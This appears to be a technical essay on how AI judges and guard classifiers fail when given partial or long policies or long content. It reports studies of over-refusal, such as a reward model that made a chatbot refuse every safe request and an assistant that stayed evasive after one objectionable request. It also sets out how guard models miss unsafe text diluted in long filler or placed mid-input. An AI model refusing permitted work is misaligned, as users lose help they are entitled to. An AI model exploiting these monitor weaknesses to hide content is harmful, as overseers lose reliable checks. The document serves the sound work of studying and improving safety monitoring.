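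Setting *d* equal to *f* is an approximation, since judges also apply their own standards. A judge that never received a rule against threats would probably flag many threats anyway, but it would have no reason to flag a response with three haiku when the developer had asked for one. Truncation therefore most weakens the enforcement of rules that the judge would not apply without being told.

Some rules contradict how the judge would decide without them. In OpenAI's tobacco example, a judge without the section on assuming best intentions might flag the business plan more often than the reply that demands an ethical justification. Then *d* is lower than *f*, and a larger penalty strengthens the model's incentive to break the rule. Suppose the judge flags the plan 50 percentage points more often, and demanding a justification lowers the model's helpfulness score by 0.3. The model would still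 learn to supply the plan with a penalty of 0.5, but would learn to question the user with a penalty of 1.

### Lost prohibitions and lost exceptions

The trained model becomes too permissive when the judge's copy of the specification is missing a prohibition, and too restrictive when it is missing an exception, because the judge then flags replies that the full specification allows.

One of the rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built in 2022, shows both effects. It bans financial advice, then notes that general questions about investment are fine (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). If truncation removed the whole rule, the judge would have little basis for flagging a response that told a user which shares to buy. If it removed only the note, the judge might flag an explanation of index funds.

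A model gives up some helpfulness, *G*, when it refuses a permitted request. If the judge never flags refusals, refusing scores higher than answering when *f* × *L* is greater than *G*. With the earlier scores of 0.7 for an answer and 0.3 for a refusal, *G* is 0.4. At a false-alarm rate *f* of 5% and a penalty *L* of 1, the answer scores 0.65 on average, so the model learns to answer. If losing the exception raises the false-alarm rate to 60% for such questions, the answer averages only 0.1 and the model learns to refuse. A larger penalty makes refusal even more favorable, but it has no effect when the judge has lost a prohibition. A developer who raises all penalties in response to missed violations could therefore make the model refuse more without fixing the violations.

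Anthropic had a similar problem with human judges. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier assistant that often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless reply, with no instruction about evasiveness, and a refusal is harmless. Bai and colleagues think this probably produced a lot of training data that favoured evasion. When they later compared models, they told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

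### What published methods give the judge

Developers have mostly avoided giving a judge used in training one long document of rules. In Constitutional AI, which introduced RLAIF for harmlessness, the judge received a conversation, two replies and one principle, drawn at random from a list of 16 for each comparison. It also read a few worked examples, each with its own randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues then trained a reward model on the judge's probabilities for the two replies and on human judgments of helpfulness.

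A length limit is unlikely to remove a principle from such a short input. Each principle shaped about 11,400 of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, but the judge never applied the whole list to one pair of replies. If only one of the 16 principles covered a violation, the judge might give the compliant reply a 90% chance of being better under that principle but 45% under the other 15, because the violating reply is slightly more useful. The average is just under 48%, so the reward model would learn to favour the violation a little, even though the judge applied the relevant principle well. The actual list was less exposed to this problem because many of its principles were similar and concerned harm in general.

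Bai and colleagues also found that mixing principles made the reward model's scores notably more robust than using the same principle for every comparison. Anthropic still drew principles at random in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). The paper suggests that averaging the judge's answers over all principles might give better data, but it doesn't test this because of the computation required. For the 2022 dataset, averaging would have taken about 2.9 million judgments instead of 183,000.

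Sparrow's developers wrote 23 rules and checked every one. Each rule was short enough for a rater to understand without any other context. The developers trained a reward model on people's ratings of whether a conversation broke a given rule. This model reads the conversation with one rule and estimates the probability of a violation. The training reward adds the average of the rule scores to a score for how much people would like the reply.

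When rule scores are averaged, the penalty for breaking each rule shrinks as the list grows. With 23 rules, one violation can lower the average by at most 1/23, or about 4%. Glaese and colleagues rescaled the rule scores before adding them, so 4% is not the final penalty, but a longer list will usually still give each rule less weight. In the reward condition, adding rules lowers *L* for the existing ones even if the judge detects every violation.

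OpenAI divided its policy into smaller pieces for *Rule-Based Rewards*. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke it down into 21 yes-or-no statements, such as whether a reply contains an apology or judgmental language. They did so because they had observed that language models classify specific points more accurately than they rate a reply against a large policy. The method works as follows:

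1. A classifier labels the user's request as one to answer, one to refuse outright, or one to decline with care, as with self-harm.
2. A judge estimates the probability that each relevant statement is true of the reply.
3. A program multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds the total to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

Software chooses the weights so that good replies in an artificial set outscore bad ones after helpfulness is included. In effect, it searches for penalties that satisfy the reward condition. People can still miss a rule when they break the policy into statements, and the weights cannot cover a rule that has no statement.

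Labelling the request first can introduce another error. People who checked the automatic labels agreed with 85% of the labels for requests to answer, 90% for outright refusals and 96% for careful ones. If the classifier wrongly marks a safe request for refusal, the model will earn a high reward for refusing even if the judge assesses every statement correctly.

Mu and colleagues added these scores directly during training partly because rules can get lost when a reward model has to learn them from examples. Their first model trained on human safety data refused every safe request in their test set, which gave it a "perfect" safety score. Its reward model had seen too few examples of annotators ranking such refusals poorly. Safety examples made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to cause the failure. The researchers fixed it by adding poorly ranked refusals to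 the data for all safe requests.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the specification to the model itself. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and puts the relevant safety text in its instructions for each conversation. The model writes its reasoning and a reply, and a reward model that can see the policies filters the results. OpenAI then removes the safety text from the examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policies and reason about them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the trained model's replies.

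OpenAI tailors the safety text to the category of the request. OpenAI does not explain why in its announcement, but according to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), including a comprehensive policy makes the input long, which raises costs and delays, and the model may miss specific instructions. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method, pairs each request with the policy for one of eight categories. For example, it puts a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details in the category on privacy and personal data.

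Shorter policy text tailored to each category lowers the risk of truncation, but it makes the category label critical. If the label is wrong, the model writes its example without the relevant rule. If the reward model uses the same label to choose its policy text, it also lacks that rule, so it will not filter out the bad example.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much longer specifications, and both connect them to training. OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance". Azar reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate synthetic training data as well as to rank responses. The model evidently learns some of the text itself. According to Willison, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document on its values that was not in its instructions, and Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the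 document in training.

Neither company appears to have published how much of its document it gives the judge that ranks two replies during training. The companies may supply the whole text, selected sections or separate questions based on it. A model that can recite its constitution has learned from the text at some stage, but the judge that ranked its replies may still have received only part of it.

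### When the trained model becomes the judge

Developers often use one generation of models to judge the next, which can pass errors on. Suppose a judge without a certain rule still flags 15% of violations because they look wrong on other grounds, and never flags compliant replies. If breaking the rule adds 0.2 to the reward and being flagged subtracts 1, breaking it raises the expected reward by 0.05. A model trained on these verdicts learns to treat such replies as acceptable. If that model then serves as the judge and flags only 5% of violations, breaking the rule raises the expected reward by 0.15. The penalty needed to cancel the gain rises from 1.33 to 4.

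*On Deliberative Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that using a model to judge its own outputs during training will "crystalize and expand" any mistakes in the starting conditions. The essay also notes that OpenAI checks the results against human evaluations outside the training loop. That check could catch a lost rule if the human evaluators know the rule and some of the test conversations involve it.

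Restoring the missing text should help, because the new judge can then read the rule. It may not fully solve the problem if training has made the judge more lenient about that kind of reply. Errors can also remain in the data, because a developer who replaces a faulty judge but keeps the examples it approved will still train the next model on the old judge's verdicts.

Mu and colleagues had a related problem with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which led the chatbot trained on its scores to refuse too many safe requests. Adding the rule-based scores reduced these refusals by about 10 percentage points and slightly improved safety, so a correct judge can partly counteract an outdated one without anyone relabelling the data.

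Mu and colleagues also chose a different kind of judge, a model trained only to be helpful, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely. Such a model has not had the safety training that its verdicts will shape, so it is less likely to pass on errors from an earlier round.

### What researchers have measured

The Sparrow experiments come close to testing what happens when the judge loses every rule. When Glaese and colleagues trained a model only on people's preferences, raters liked its replies much more, but it broke more rules when people tried to provoke it. Adding the rule scores to the reward lowered the violation rate. This is consistent with the reward condition when violations make replies more appealing. Losing one rule out of 23 could have a different effect, though, because the model might generalise from the rest.

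The final version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of such conversations. It improved on most rules but not on those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical or legal advice. To protect raters' well-being, the researchers had collected less data on these rules, so the reward model may have detected violations of them less reliably. They suggest two other causes: Sparrow often found persuasive web pages that supported a rule-breaking answer, and many of the people who chose the best reply had never worked with the rules. Either would raise *H* without changing *d*, and the experiment cannot separate the three causes.

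Mu and colleagues varied the judge more directly, by using models of four sizes. The table shows each judge's average accuracy on the individual statements and how often the combined reward ranked a worse reply above the ideal one.

| Judge | Accuracy on statements | Ranking errors, requests to refuse outright | Ranking errors, safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
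| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The smaller judges made most of their ranking errors on safe requests, and the chatbots trained with them refused more safe requests. The chatbots' safety stayed about the same across judges, so a developer who looked only for harmful replies would have concluded that a smaller judge was good enough.

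Average accuracy can also hide a judge that detects nothing. The extra-small judge was right 2.9% of the time about whether a reply contained threatening language, and the small judge was right 97.6% of the time. For disallowed content, the figures were 7.4% and 92.5%. Each pair adds up to about 100%, as expected if one judge nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always answered no. If so, the small judge's detection and false-alarm rates were close to zero on both statements despite its accuracy above 90%, and no weight could turn its answers into a useful penalty.

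The same researchers tested larger penalties by setting the weights by hand and then multiplying them by ten, which increased the rewards for good replies as well as the penalties for bad ones. The share of replies without disallowed content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, while the share of safe requests that the chatbot answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. (The appendix table seems to have these two columns swapped, judging by the paper's description of the result.) The large judge was accurate on most statements, so the experiment shows what a larger penalty does when detection already works. The result matches the prediction that stronger penalties reduce violations but increase unnecessary refusals.

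The closest experiment on leaving out a single policy is in *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026). The researchers built a system that lets an operator switch individual safety policies on or off for a language model. A second network reads the active policies and produces a small set of extra weights to add to the model. To create training data, the researchers had the model answer each harmful request four times: with only the relevant policy in its input, with no policy, with all the policies, and with all except the relevant one. They trained the system on all four kinds of answer so that its replies would match whichever policies an operator had switched on.

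With every policy on, the larger of two models gave safe replies to 97.6% of harmful requests from the main test set. With the relevant policy off, a version that had gone through only the first of two training stages gave safe replies to 90.9%. The smaller model's figures were 90.1% and 83.9%. The difference in training makes these comparisons rough. The researchers removed the policy from the model that wrote the answers, not from a judge, and deliberately taught the system to behave differently without it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn the effect of a missing policy from examples, but not how much it would learn if a policy were accidentally left out of a judge's input.

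Switching off a policy made less difference in categories such as violence, where the original model already refused most requests. So truncating a specification would probably matter more for rules that the model does not follow by default.

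## Policy classifiers given long policies or long content

A policy classifier may receive a long policy, long content or both. Platforms act on its verdicts as posts and replies arrive, so a missed rule affects users directly, with no training step in between. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave classifiers longer and more complicated policies for the same conversations. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short unsafe texts inside increasingly long passages of harmless writing.

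### One conversation under three policies

Zhang and colleagues used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The conversations average about 13 turns and cover ten areas, such as privacy, fraud and content moderation. Each conversation has three policies, for a total of 3,000. The classifier must list every rule the chatbot broke.

In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store voice recordings from smart home devices without asking for consent each time. Over ten turns, the chatbot provides database fields, storage code and anonymisation methods, and keeps reminding the founder to consult a lawyer. The first policy has 17 independent rules. According to the answer key, the chatbot broke six of them, including one against offering anonymisation as a way to avoid consent requirements.

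The second policy adds 13 rules that change how the first 17 apply. One waives the anonymisation rule if the conversation names a strict privacy law and the chatbot warns that anonymisation may not replace consent. Both conditions are met here. Another tightens the standard for code examples when the user mentions a deadline, so the reminder to see a lawyer is no longer enough. The new answer key has seven violations, only three of which were in the old one. A classifier that ignored the added rules would report three violations that no longer count and miss four new ones.

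The third policy expresses similar rules through an invented legal framework, so that a classifier cannot rely on what it learned about privacy in training. The framework defines a state called Lapsed Standing, which begins once the chatbot has provided ready-to-use technical material and the user has disclosed that the company is unregistered. After that, the chatbot must not provide any more of this material. The founder says in the fifth turn that the company is not fully registered, so the code in the seventh turn is a violation. To find it, a classifier has to combine two definitions, a rule and two turns.

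These are the averages for each kind of policy, with the share of conversations in which three models listed exactly the right rules:

| Policy | Rules | Rules broken | Input tokens | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16.1 | 5.5 | 1,600 | 54.0% | 58.1% | 38.6% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 | 2,800 | 35.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% |
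| Invented framework | 33.0 | 6.8 | 4,300 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

The longest input, including the conversation, is only about 5,900 tokens. That fits easily into these models' context windows, so no input was truncated, and length alone is unlikely to explain much of the frontier models' decline.

### How much the number of rules explains

If GPT-5.5 is equally accurate on every rule and its errors are independent, its scores imply an accuracy per rule of about 96.2% on the first kind of policy, 96.4% on the second and 94.0% on the third. The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% could therefore come almost entirely from the extra rules. The further drop to 12.9% on the 33-rule policies could not, because an accuracy of 96.2% per rule would still produce a perfect list for about 28% of them.

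Zhang and colleagues also report a measure of individual errors that can be used to check this estimate. It divides the number of missed and wrongly flagged rules by the number of rules that either the model or the answer key listed as broken. GPT-5.5's figures for the three kinds of policy were 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8%. Combined with the average number of violations, these imply that it judged 96.1–96.5% of rules correctly on the first kind, 96.0–96.6% on the second and 91–94% on the third. The exact value within each range depends on how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. The first two ranges agree closely with the estimates from perfect lists.

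Other models do not all fit this pattern. Of the ten frontier models, five did at least as well on the second kind of policy as the baseline predicts from their first score, and five did worse. The baseline predicts that Grok 4.3 would produce a perfect list 32% of the time, but it did so only 19.3% of the time. For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the baseline predicts 18%, but the result was 2.0%. That model's errors rose from about one rule per conversation to between three and seven, so the exceptions and conditions themselves must have caused much of its decline.

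The implied accuracies are averages over rules of very different difficulty. A classifier that flagged nothing would be correct on 78% of the rules in the second kind of policy, because most of them are not broken in any one conversation. Errors are also not independent, because a classifier that misapplies an exception can get both the exception and the rule it modifies wrong.

GPT-5.4 wrote the first kind of policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro the second and Claude Opus 4.6 the third, so some of the differences in difficulty may come from how each model writes rules.

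Errors in the answer key would lower scores more on longer policies. Three language models voted on each label, and human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed. If even 1% of the labels were wrong, independently of each other, a perfect classifier would match the whole key in about 85% of cases with 16 rules and 72% with 33. Some labels are open to argument. In the start-up conversation, one label marks the chatbot as failing to warn that a boss's approval needs independent legal verification. The chatbot had said, "Authority claims like that need verification", which some readers would accept as the warning. Zhang and colleagues did not measure trained people's performance on the task.

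The scores also exclude refusals. GPT-5.5 declined to assess 7.9% of the cases, and counting these as failures would lower its average rate of perfect lists from 34.9% to about 32%.

### What the classifiers got wrong

When the rules were independent, most errors involved rules that the conversation contained enough evidence to decide. Far fewer involved rules that only shared a topic with the conversation. Models often matched a keyword without checking who had made a claim or whether the chatbot had endorsed it. GPT-5.5, for instance, could treat a statement the chatbot had attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own.

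Exceptions became the main source of error in the second kind of policy. Models often applied an exception because one phrase matched its conditions, although other parts of the conversation ruled it out. The classifier can then miss a real violation even though its input includes both the rule and the exception.

In the invented frameworks, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a conditional rule as broken when it should have listed the rule that the condition modifies. This counts as one false alarm and one miss, even if the model has recognised the underlying problem. A platform that only needs to decide whether to block the reply would still get the right answer. The mistake matters more if the penalty depends on the rule, or if the platform tells users which rule they broke.

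Requiring an exact list of broken rules is therefore a stricter test than most moderation needs. The average conversation in SafePyramid breaks between five and seven rules, so a classifier could miss several and still correctly block it. Because violations are so common in SafePyramid, it is also a poor guide to how often a classifier would flag a conversation that breaks no rules.

Reasoning helped most with the complicated policies. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and highest reasoning effort, using a score that gives partial credit. The highest setting added 14.5 points on invented frameworks and 5.5 on policies with exceptions, but made little difference with independent rules. The results in the table above come from the frontier models' strongest settings. An operator who tests a cheaper setting on a simple policy could conclude that it works just as well, then get much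 worse results once exceptions are added to the policy.

### Asking about one rule at a time

The researchers also tested some classifiers with per-rule judging and compared it with whole-policy judging, mainly by the partial-credit score. In a conversation with six violations, a classifier earns full credit for listing exactly the rules that were violated. It earns half credit if the list has one missing rule, one wrong rule or both, and no credit for anything worse.

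| Classifier and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework | All scored cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7 | 56.8 | 32.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 65.3 | 64.7 | 27.2 | 52.4 |

The guard model's overall score more than doubled, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. The guard model's share of perfect lists rose from 13.6% to 32.3%, and GPT-5.5's rose from 34.9% to 37.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the guard model can interpret most rules but is poor at combining them into a verdict on a full policy.

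That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison changes two things at once. The single-rule questions also came with the relevant parts of the policy, already organised, so the classifier no longer had to work out which exceptions applied to which rule. This seems to have helped a lot. GPT-5.5 scored higher on policies with exceptions than on independent rules, even though the list was nearly twice as long. An operator who sends rules one at a time without linking each to its exceptions should not expect the same gain.

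The independent rules give a cleaner comparison because there is little other context to organise. On these rules, the guard model gained 8.5 points and GPT-5.5 lost 6.2. GPT-5.5's loss may come from more false alarms, since the judges in Liao and colleagues' experiments flagged violations more readily when given a rule alone.

Asking about each rule separately cannot help a classifier that misapplies single rules. Three smaller guard models could only assess one rule at a time, and their overall partial-credit scores were 27.6 for FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B, 6.5 for DynaGuard-8B and 0.6 for ShieldLM-14B. On independent rules, ShieldLM's error measure was 64%, about what it would have been if the model had flagged every rule in every policy.

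On 900 cases, the researchers also tried keeping the policy whole and running the model inside software for coding agents, which lets it divide a task into steps and check its work. The share of Claude Opus 4.7's lists that were perfect rose from 33.3% to 41.1% on policies with exceptions, but only from 19.4% to 20.4% on invented frameworks.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and the length of policies

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's own multi-policy test. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 32.5% (OpenAI, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025), so training on policy labelling added about 14 points.

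The smaller classifier scored 43.6%, less than three points below the larger one. The two differ less in size than their names suggest, because the larger uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters at a time and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of 21 billion, according to OpenAI's download page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. They also performed similarly on SafePyramid's independent rules, with perfect lists in 38.6% and 36.8% of conversations.

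OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard reading a policy. An operator with a stable policy and enough labelled data may therefore do better with such a classifier, though policy changes have no effect until the operator retrains it.

OpenAI combines the two methods in some areas, such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers select content that might be relevant, and a larger internal model called Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. This saves computing power, which matters because OpenAI says safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

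In such a system, both stages have to catch a violation. If the first stage passes on 95% of violations and the second detects 90% of those, the system detects 85.5%. A policy change can also take effect in the second stage but not the first. Suppose a platform bans a new slang term for a drug. The second stage can apply the ban as soon as the policy text changes, but the first stage may not recognise the term and so may not pass on posts that contain it. Those misses would not appear in the second stage's records, since it never received the posts.

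xinli95 gives 400 to 600 tokens as the best policy length for gpt-oss-safeguard in early testing. That range comes from a third-party guide. OpenAI's download page recommends no length and refers developers to a separate prompting guide.

SafePyramid offers a rough check on this advice. The start-up founder's first policy has just over 400 words, which puts it near the top of the recommended range. For policies of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b produced a perfect list 38.6% of the time, so keeping a policy short does not ensure the model applies all of it. For the policies with exceptions, which are about 1,200 tokens longer, the rate was 2.0%. These policies are still far below the 10,000 tokens at which xinli95 says the model gives reasonable output. A policy with 30 interacting rules can therefore fail at under 2,000 tokens.

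Shortening a policy by deleting exceptions also causes problems. xinli95 recommends avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", which can make verdicts inconsistent, and adding a way to send ambiguous cases to a person. An author who only removes those words may turn a rule with unstated exceptions into an absolute ban.

Developers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy supplied. A rule that appears in the reasoning may not be in the input, so anyone who uses the reasoning to check which rules the model received has to compare it with the policy itself.

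### Long content around a short violation

Chen and colleagues tested guard models on increasingly long content while keeping the rules the same. They took short texts that 17 existing safety tests had labelled safe or unsafe, embedded each one in English Wikipedia passages to reach a total of between 256 and 32,768 words, and had the models classify the result. Most of these models use built-in categories of harm rather than a policy that the operator writes.

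The researchers tested 13 guard models. Two can return an intermediate label, "controversial", which the researchers counted once as unsafe and once as safe, giving 15 sets of results. With each model counted once, under its stricter setting, the average detection rate fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768. The share of safe texts the models passed changed by only about one percentage point on average.

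| Guard model | Detection, 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe texts passed, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 95.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 98.3% |
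| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

ShieldGemma passed every long text, safe or unsafe. An operator who monitored only complaints about wrongly blocked content would think it was working perfectly. Google built it on Gemma 2, so its window is probably about 8,000 tokens, too small for the two longest inputs, yet it returned a valid verdict every time. Even at 4,096 words, which should have fit, it missed more than nine in ten unsafe texts.

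WildGuard failed more visibly. At 32,768 words, about 40% of its outputs contained no verdict that the researchers' program could read. The researchers counted these outputs as errors, which is why WildGuard appears to have passed only 56.9% of safe texts. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the most robust model at the longest length, 6.5% of outputs were unreadable. If these were spread evenly over safe and unsafe texts, the model detected about 74% of the violations on which it gave a readable verdict.

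Guard models also detected unsafe text in user messages more often when it was at either end than in the middle, and the gap grew from about 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. In chatbot replies, detection was better only at the beginning. A reply that becomes harmful near its end is therefore hard to catch, even though the last words are closest to where the model gives its verdict.

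Filler on the same topic as the unsafe text made detection slightly easier, by 2 to 4 percentage points on average. In *UNREAL*, by contrast, similar passages made it harder for models to answer questions. A model that has to retrieve one particular fact can confuse a similar passage with the right one, but a guard model only has to detect whether anything in the text is unsafe. Chen and colleagues suggest that related filler keeps the model more sensitive to risk. If so, it could also cause false alarms on safe texts about sensitive subjects.

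Detection declined with other kinds of filler as well as encyclopedia articles. With real chat transcripts, six guard models' average detection rate fell from 68.7% to 27.3% between the shortest and longest inputs. It fell from 83.7% to 49.0% with computer code and from 71.7% to 38.7% with Chinese Wikipedia articles.

### Why detection falls

Adding harmless text to an unsafe input makes it longer and also reduces the share of it that is unsafe. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues filled some inputs entirely with copies of the same unsafe text. As these inputs got longer, detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. They attribute most of the larger drop to dilution by the surrounding text.

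Repeating the unsafe text removes dilution, but it also puts a copy of the violation at the start, middle and end, so a model that processes one part of the input poorly can still detect the violation elsewhere. The control therefore cannot separate dilution from position bias. It does show that length makes detection worse even when the input contains no harmless text. At the greatest length, the guard models missed on average about a third of inputs that consisted only of unsafe text.

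The researchers then measured how much total attention the last token of the input, where a model computes its verdict, gave to the unsafe text in six of the models. This weight fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. The longest inputs were 128 times as long as the shortest, so each token of unsafe text still received much more weight than a token of filler, but not enough to keep the unsafe text's influence constant.

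They also measured each model's *logits*, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. The margin is the highest score for an "unsafe" answer minus the highest score for a "safe" one, and the model flags the text when the margin is positive. If those were the only two answers, a margin of 3 would mean a 95% probability of "unsafe", a margin of 1 would mean 73%, and a margin of −1 would mean 27%. When unsafe text was placed in harmless filler, the margins of all six models shrank as the input grew, and for several models many became negative. When the unsafe text was repeated instead, the margins did not consistently shrink.

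Attention, margins and detection remained correlated after Chen and colleagues controlled for length. Because this was still only a correlation, they then changed the attention directly. On inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, the six models detected 47.8% of unsafe texts. Hiding all the filler, which left only the unsafe text and the model's standard instructions, raised detection to 70.2%.

With the same amount of harmless filler visible in place of the unsafe text, the models still flagged 24.0% of the inputs. Some of the original detections may therefore have been unrelated to the violation. This matters when comparing a classifier's detection rate with the rate at which it would flag inputs without a violation, although an input with most of its text hidden is unusual and may cause odd verdicts.

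The top 5% of attention heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention on the unsafe text, depending on the model. Most of these heads already focused on unsafe text in the general-purpose models that developers had turned into guards, and safety training strengthened this focus. Multiplying these heads' attention to the unsafe text by eight raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The heads therefore influence the verdict, but the gain is small compared with the loss from long filler, so they probably explain only part of that loss.

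### Two remedies that need no retraining

The simpler remedy is to split the content into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classify each one, and flag the whole text if any chunk is flagged. Unsafe text then makes up a larger share of the input that contains it. This method works with any guard model, including one available only through an API.

The other remedy, *attention sharpening*, divides the attention scores by a number below 1 before the softmax, in the heads that are best at finding unsafe text. This widens the gaps between scores, and dividing by 0.5 doubles them. A token that scored 5 higher than each of 10,000 equally irrelevant tokens would then score 10 higher, and its attention weight would rise from 1.5% to 68.8%. The operator does not need to know where the unsafe text is, but does need access to the model's internals, so this works only with open-weight models.

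Neither remedy has a single setting that works best at every length. Chen and colleagues used part of their data to choose a setting for each range of lengths, separately for user messages and chatbot replies. In use, the guard model first processes the whole text. If it flags the text, the program keeps that verdict. Otherwise, the program applies the chosen remedy, unless doing nothing worked better on the test data.

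The table gives average F1 scores for six guard models on three sets of texts with harmless filler. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The last two sets are longer chatbot replies from other safety tests.

| Test texts | No remedy | Chunking | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 256–32,768 words | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Replies from Qwen3GuardTest | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
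| Replies from ReasoningShieldTest | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Chunking also worked much better than sharpening on the longest inputs, which were 32,768 words. The guards' average F1 score on these was 40.2 with no remedy, 56.2 with the best single sharpening setting and 78.1 with 256-word chunks. On 256-word inputs, every chunk setting did slightly worse than no remedy, apparently because there was little dilution to correct.

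Chunking helped the weakest models most. Nemotron Guard V3 rose from 53.8 to 82.8 on the main test. PolyGuard, which already handled long inputs fairly well, gained only two points on that test and lost one or two points on the sets of longer replies.

In the main test, chunking raised the false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. Detection rates inferred from the published scores rose from roughly 53% to 84% with chunking and 71% with sharpening. Both methods look clearly better by F1 because more than half of the test texts were unsafe, a far higher share than on most platforms.

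Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 long texts are unsafe. At these rates, a guard without a remedy would catch about 53 of them and wrongly flag about 1,675 safe texts. With chunking, it would catch about 84 and wrongly flag about 2,910, which is roughly 40 extra false alarms for each extra violation caught. With sharpening, the ratio would be about 28 to one. An operator might accept ratios like these for threats of violence, but probably not for rules about tone.

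Chunking used 1.4 times as many tokens as a single reading for the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many for the longest. Sharpening used 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. These figures are modest partly because most of the guards have short built-in instructions. A classifier that reads a written policy needs a copy of it with every chunk. A text of 32,768 words makes 128 chunks of 256 words, so a 600-token policy adds about 77,000 tokens, and a 10,000-token policy adds 1.28 million, about 30 times the length of the content. Discounts for repeated text can reduce the price, but the classifier still has to apply the whole policy 128 times.

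### False alarms from many chunks

Flagging a text when any chunk gets flagged gives a classifier many opportunities for a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a compliant chunk with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *N* chunks is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| Chunks | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.5% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 14.9% | 56.0% |
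| 64 | 6.2% | 47.4% | 96.2% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 72.4% | 99.9% |

A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk flags nearly half of all compliant texts that are 64 chunks long. To keep the rate for the whole text at 5%, the rate per chunk would have to be about 0.08%. A test on short texts would need thousands of compliant examples to measure a rate that low.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect with fixed chunk sizes. At 64 chunks, the guards wrongly flagged 35% to 44% of safe texts, depending on chunk size. This happens to be close to the calculated 47%, but the errors arose differently. The guards already flagged 14.2% of safe texts at 256 words without chunking, mainly because some of the embedded safe texts are borderline. If every chunk had independently carried that rate, almost every 64-chunk text would have triggered a false alarm. With 512-word chunks, the share of safe texts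 flagged rose from 14.2% to 34.9%, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of only about 0.4% for each added chunk of filler.

That low rate is partly due to the choice of filler. The researchers had screened the Wikipedia passages with several guard models and discarded any passage that at least one model flagged. Ordinary forum threads and chat transcripts haven't been screened this way, so their chunks would probably trigger more false alarms.

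Requiring two flagged chunks instead of one would lower the calculated false-alarm rate for 64 chunks at *f* = 1% from 47% to about 13%. It would also miss most violations that fit into a single chunk, the kind that chunking is best at finding. Asking about each rule separately increases false alarms further. With 30 rules and 64 chunks, a classifier gives 1,920 verdicts on one text. If errors are independent and each verdict has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, the classifier would still wrongly flag about 85% of compliant texts.

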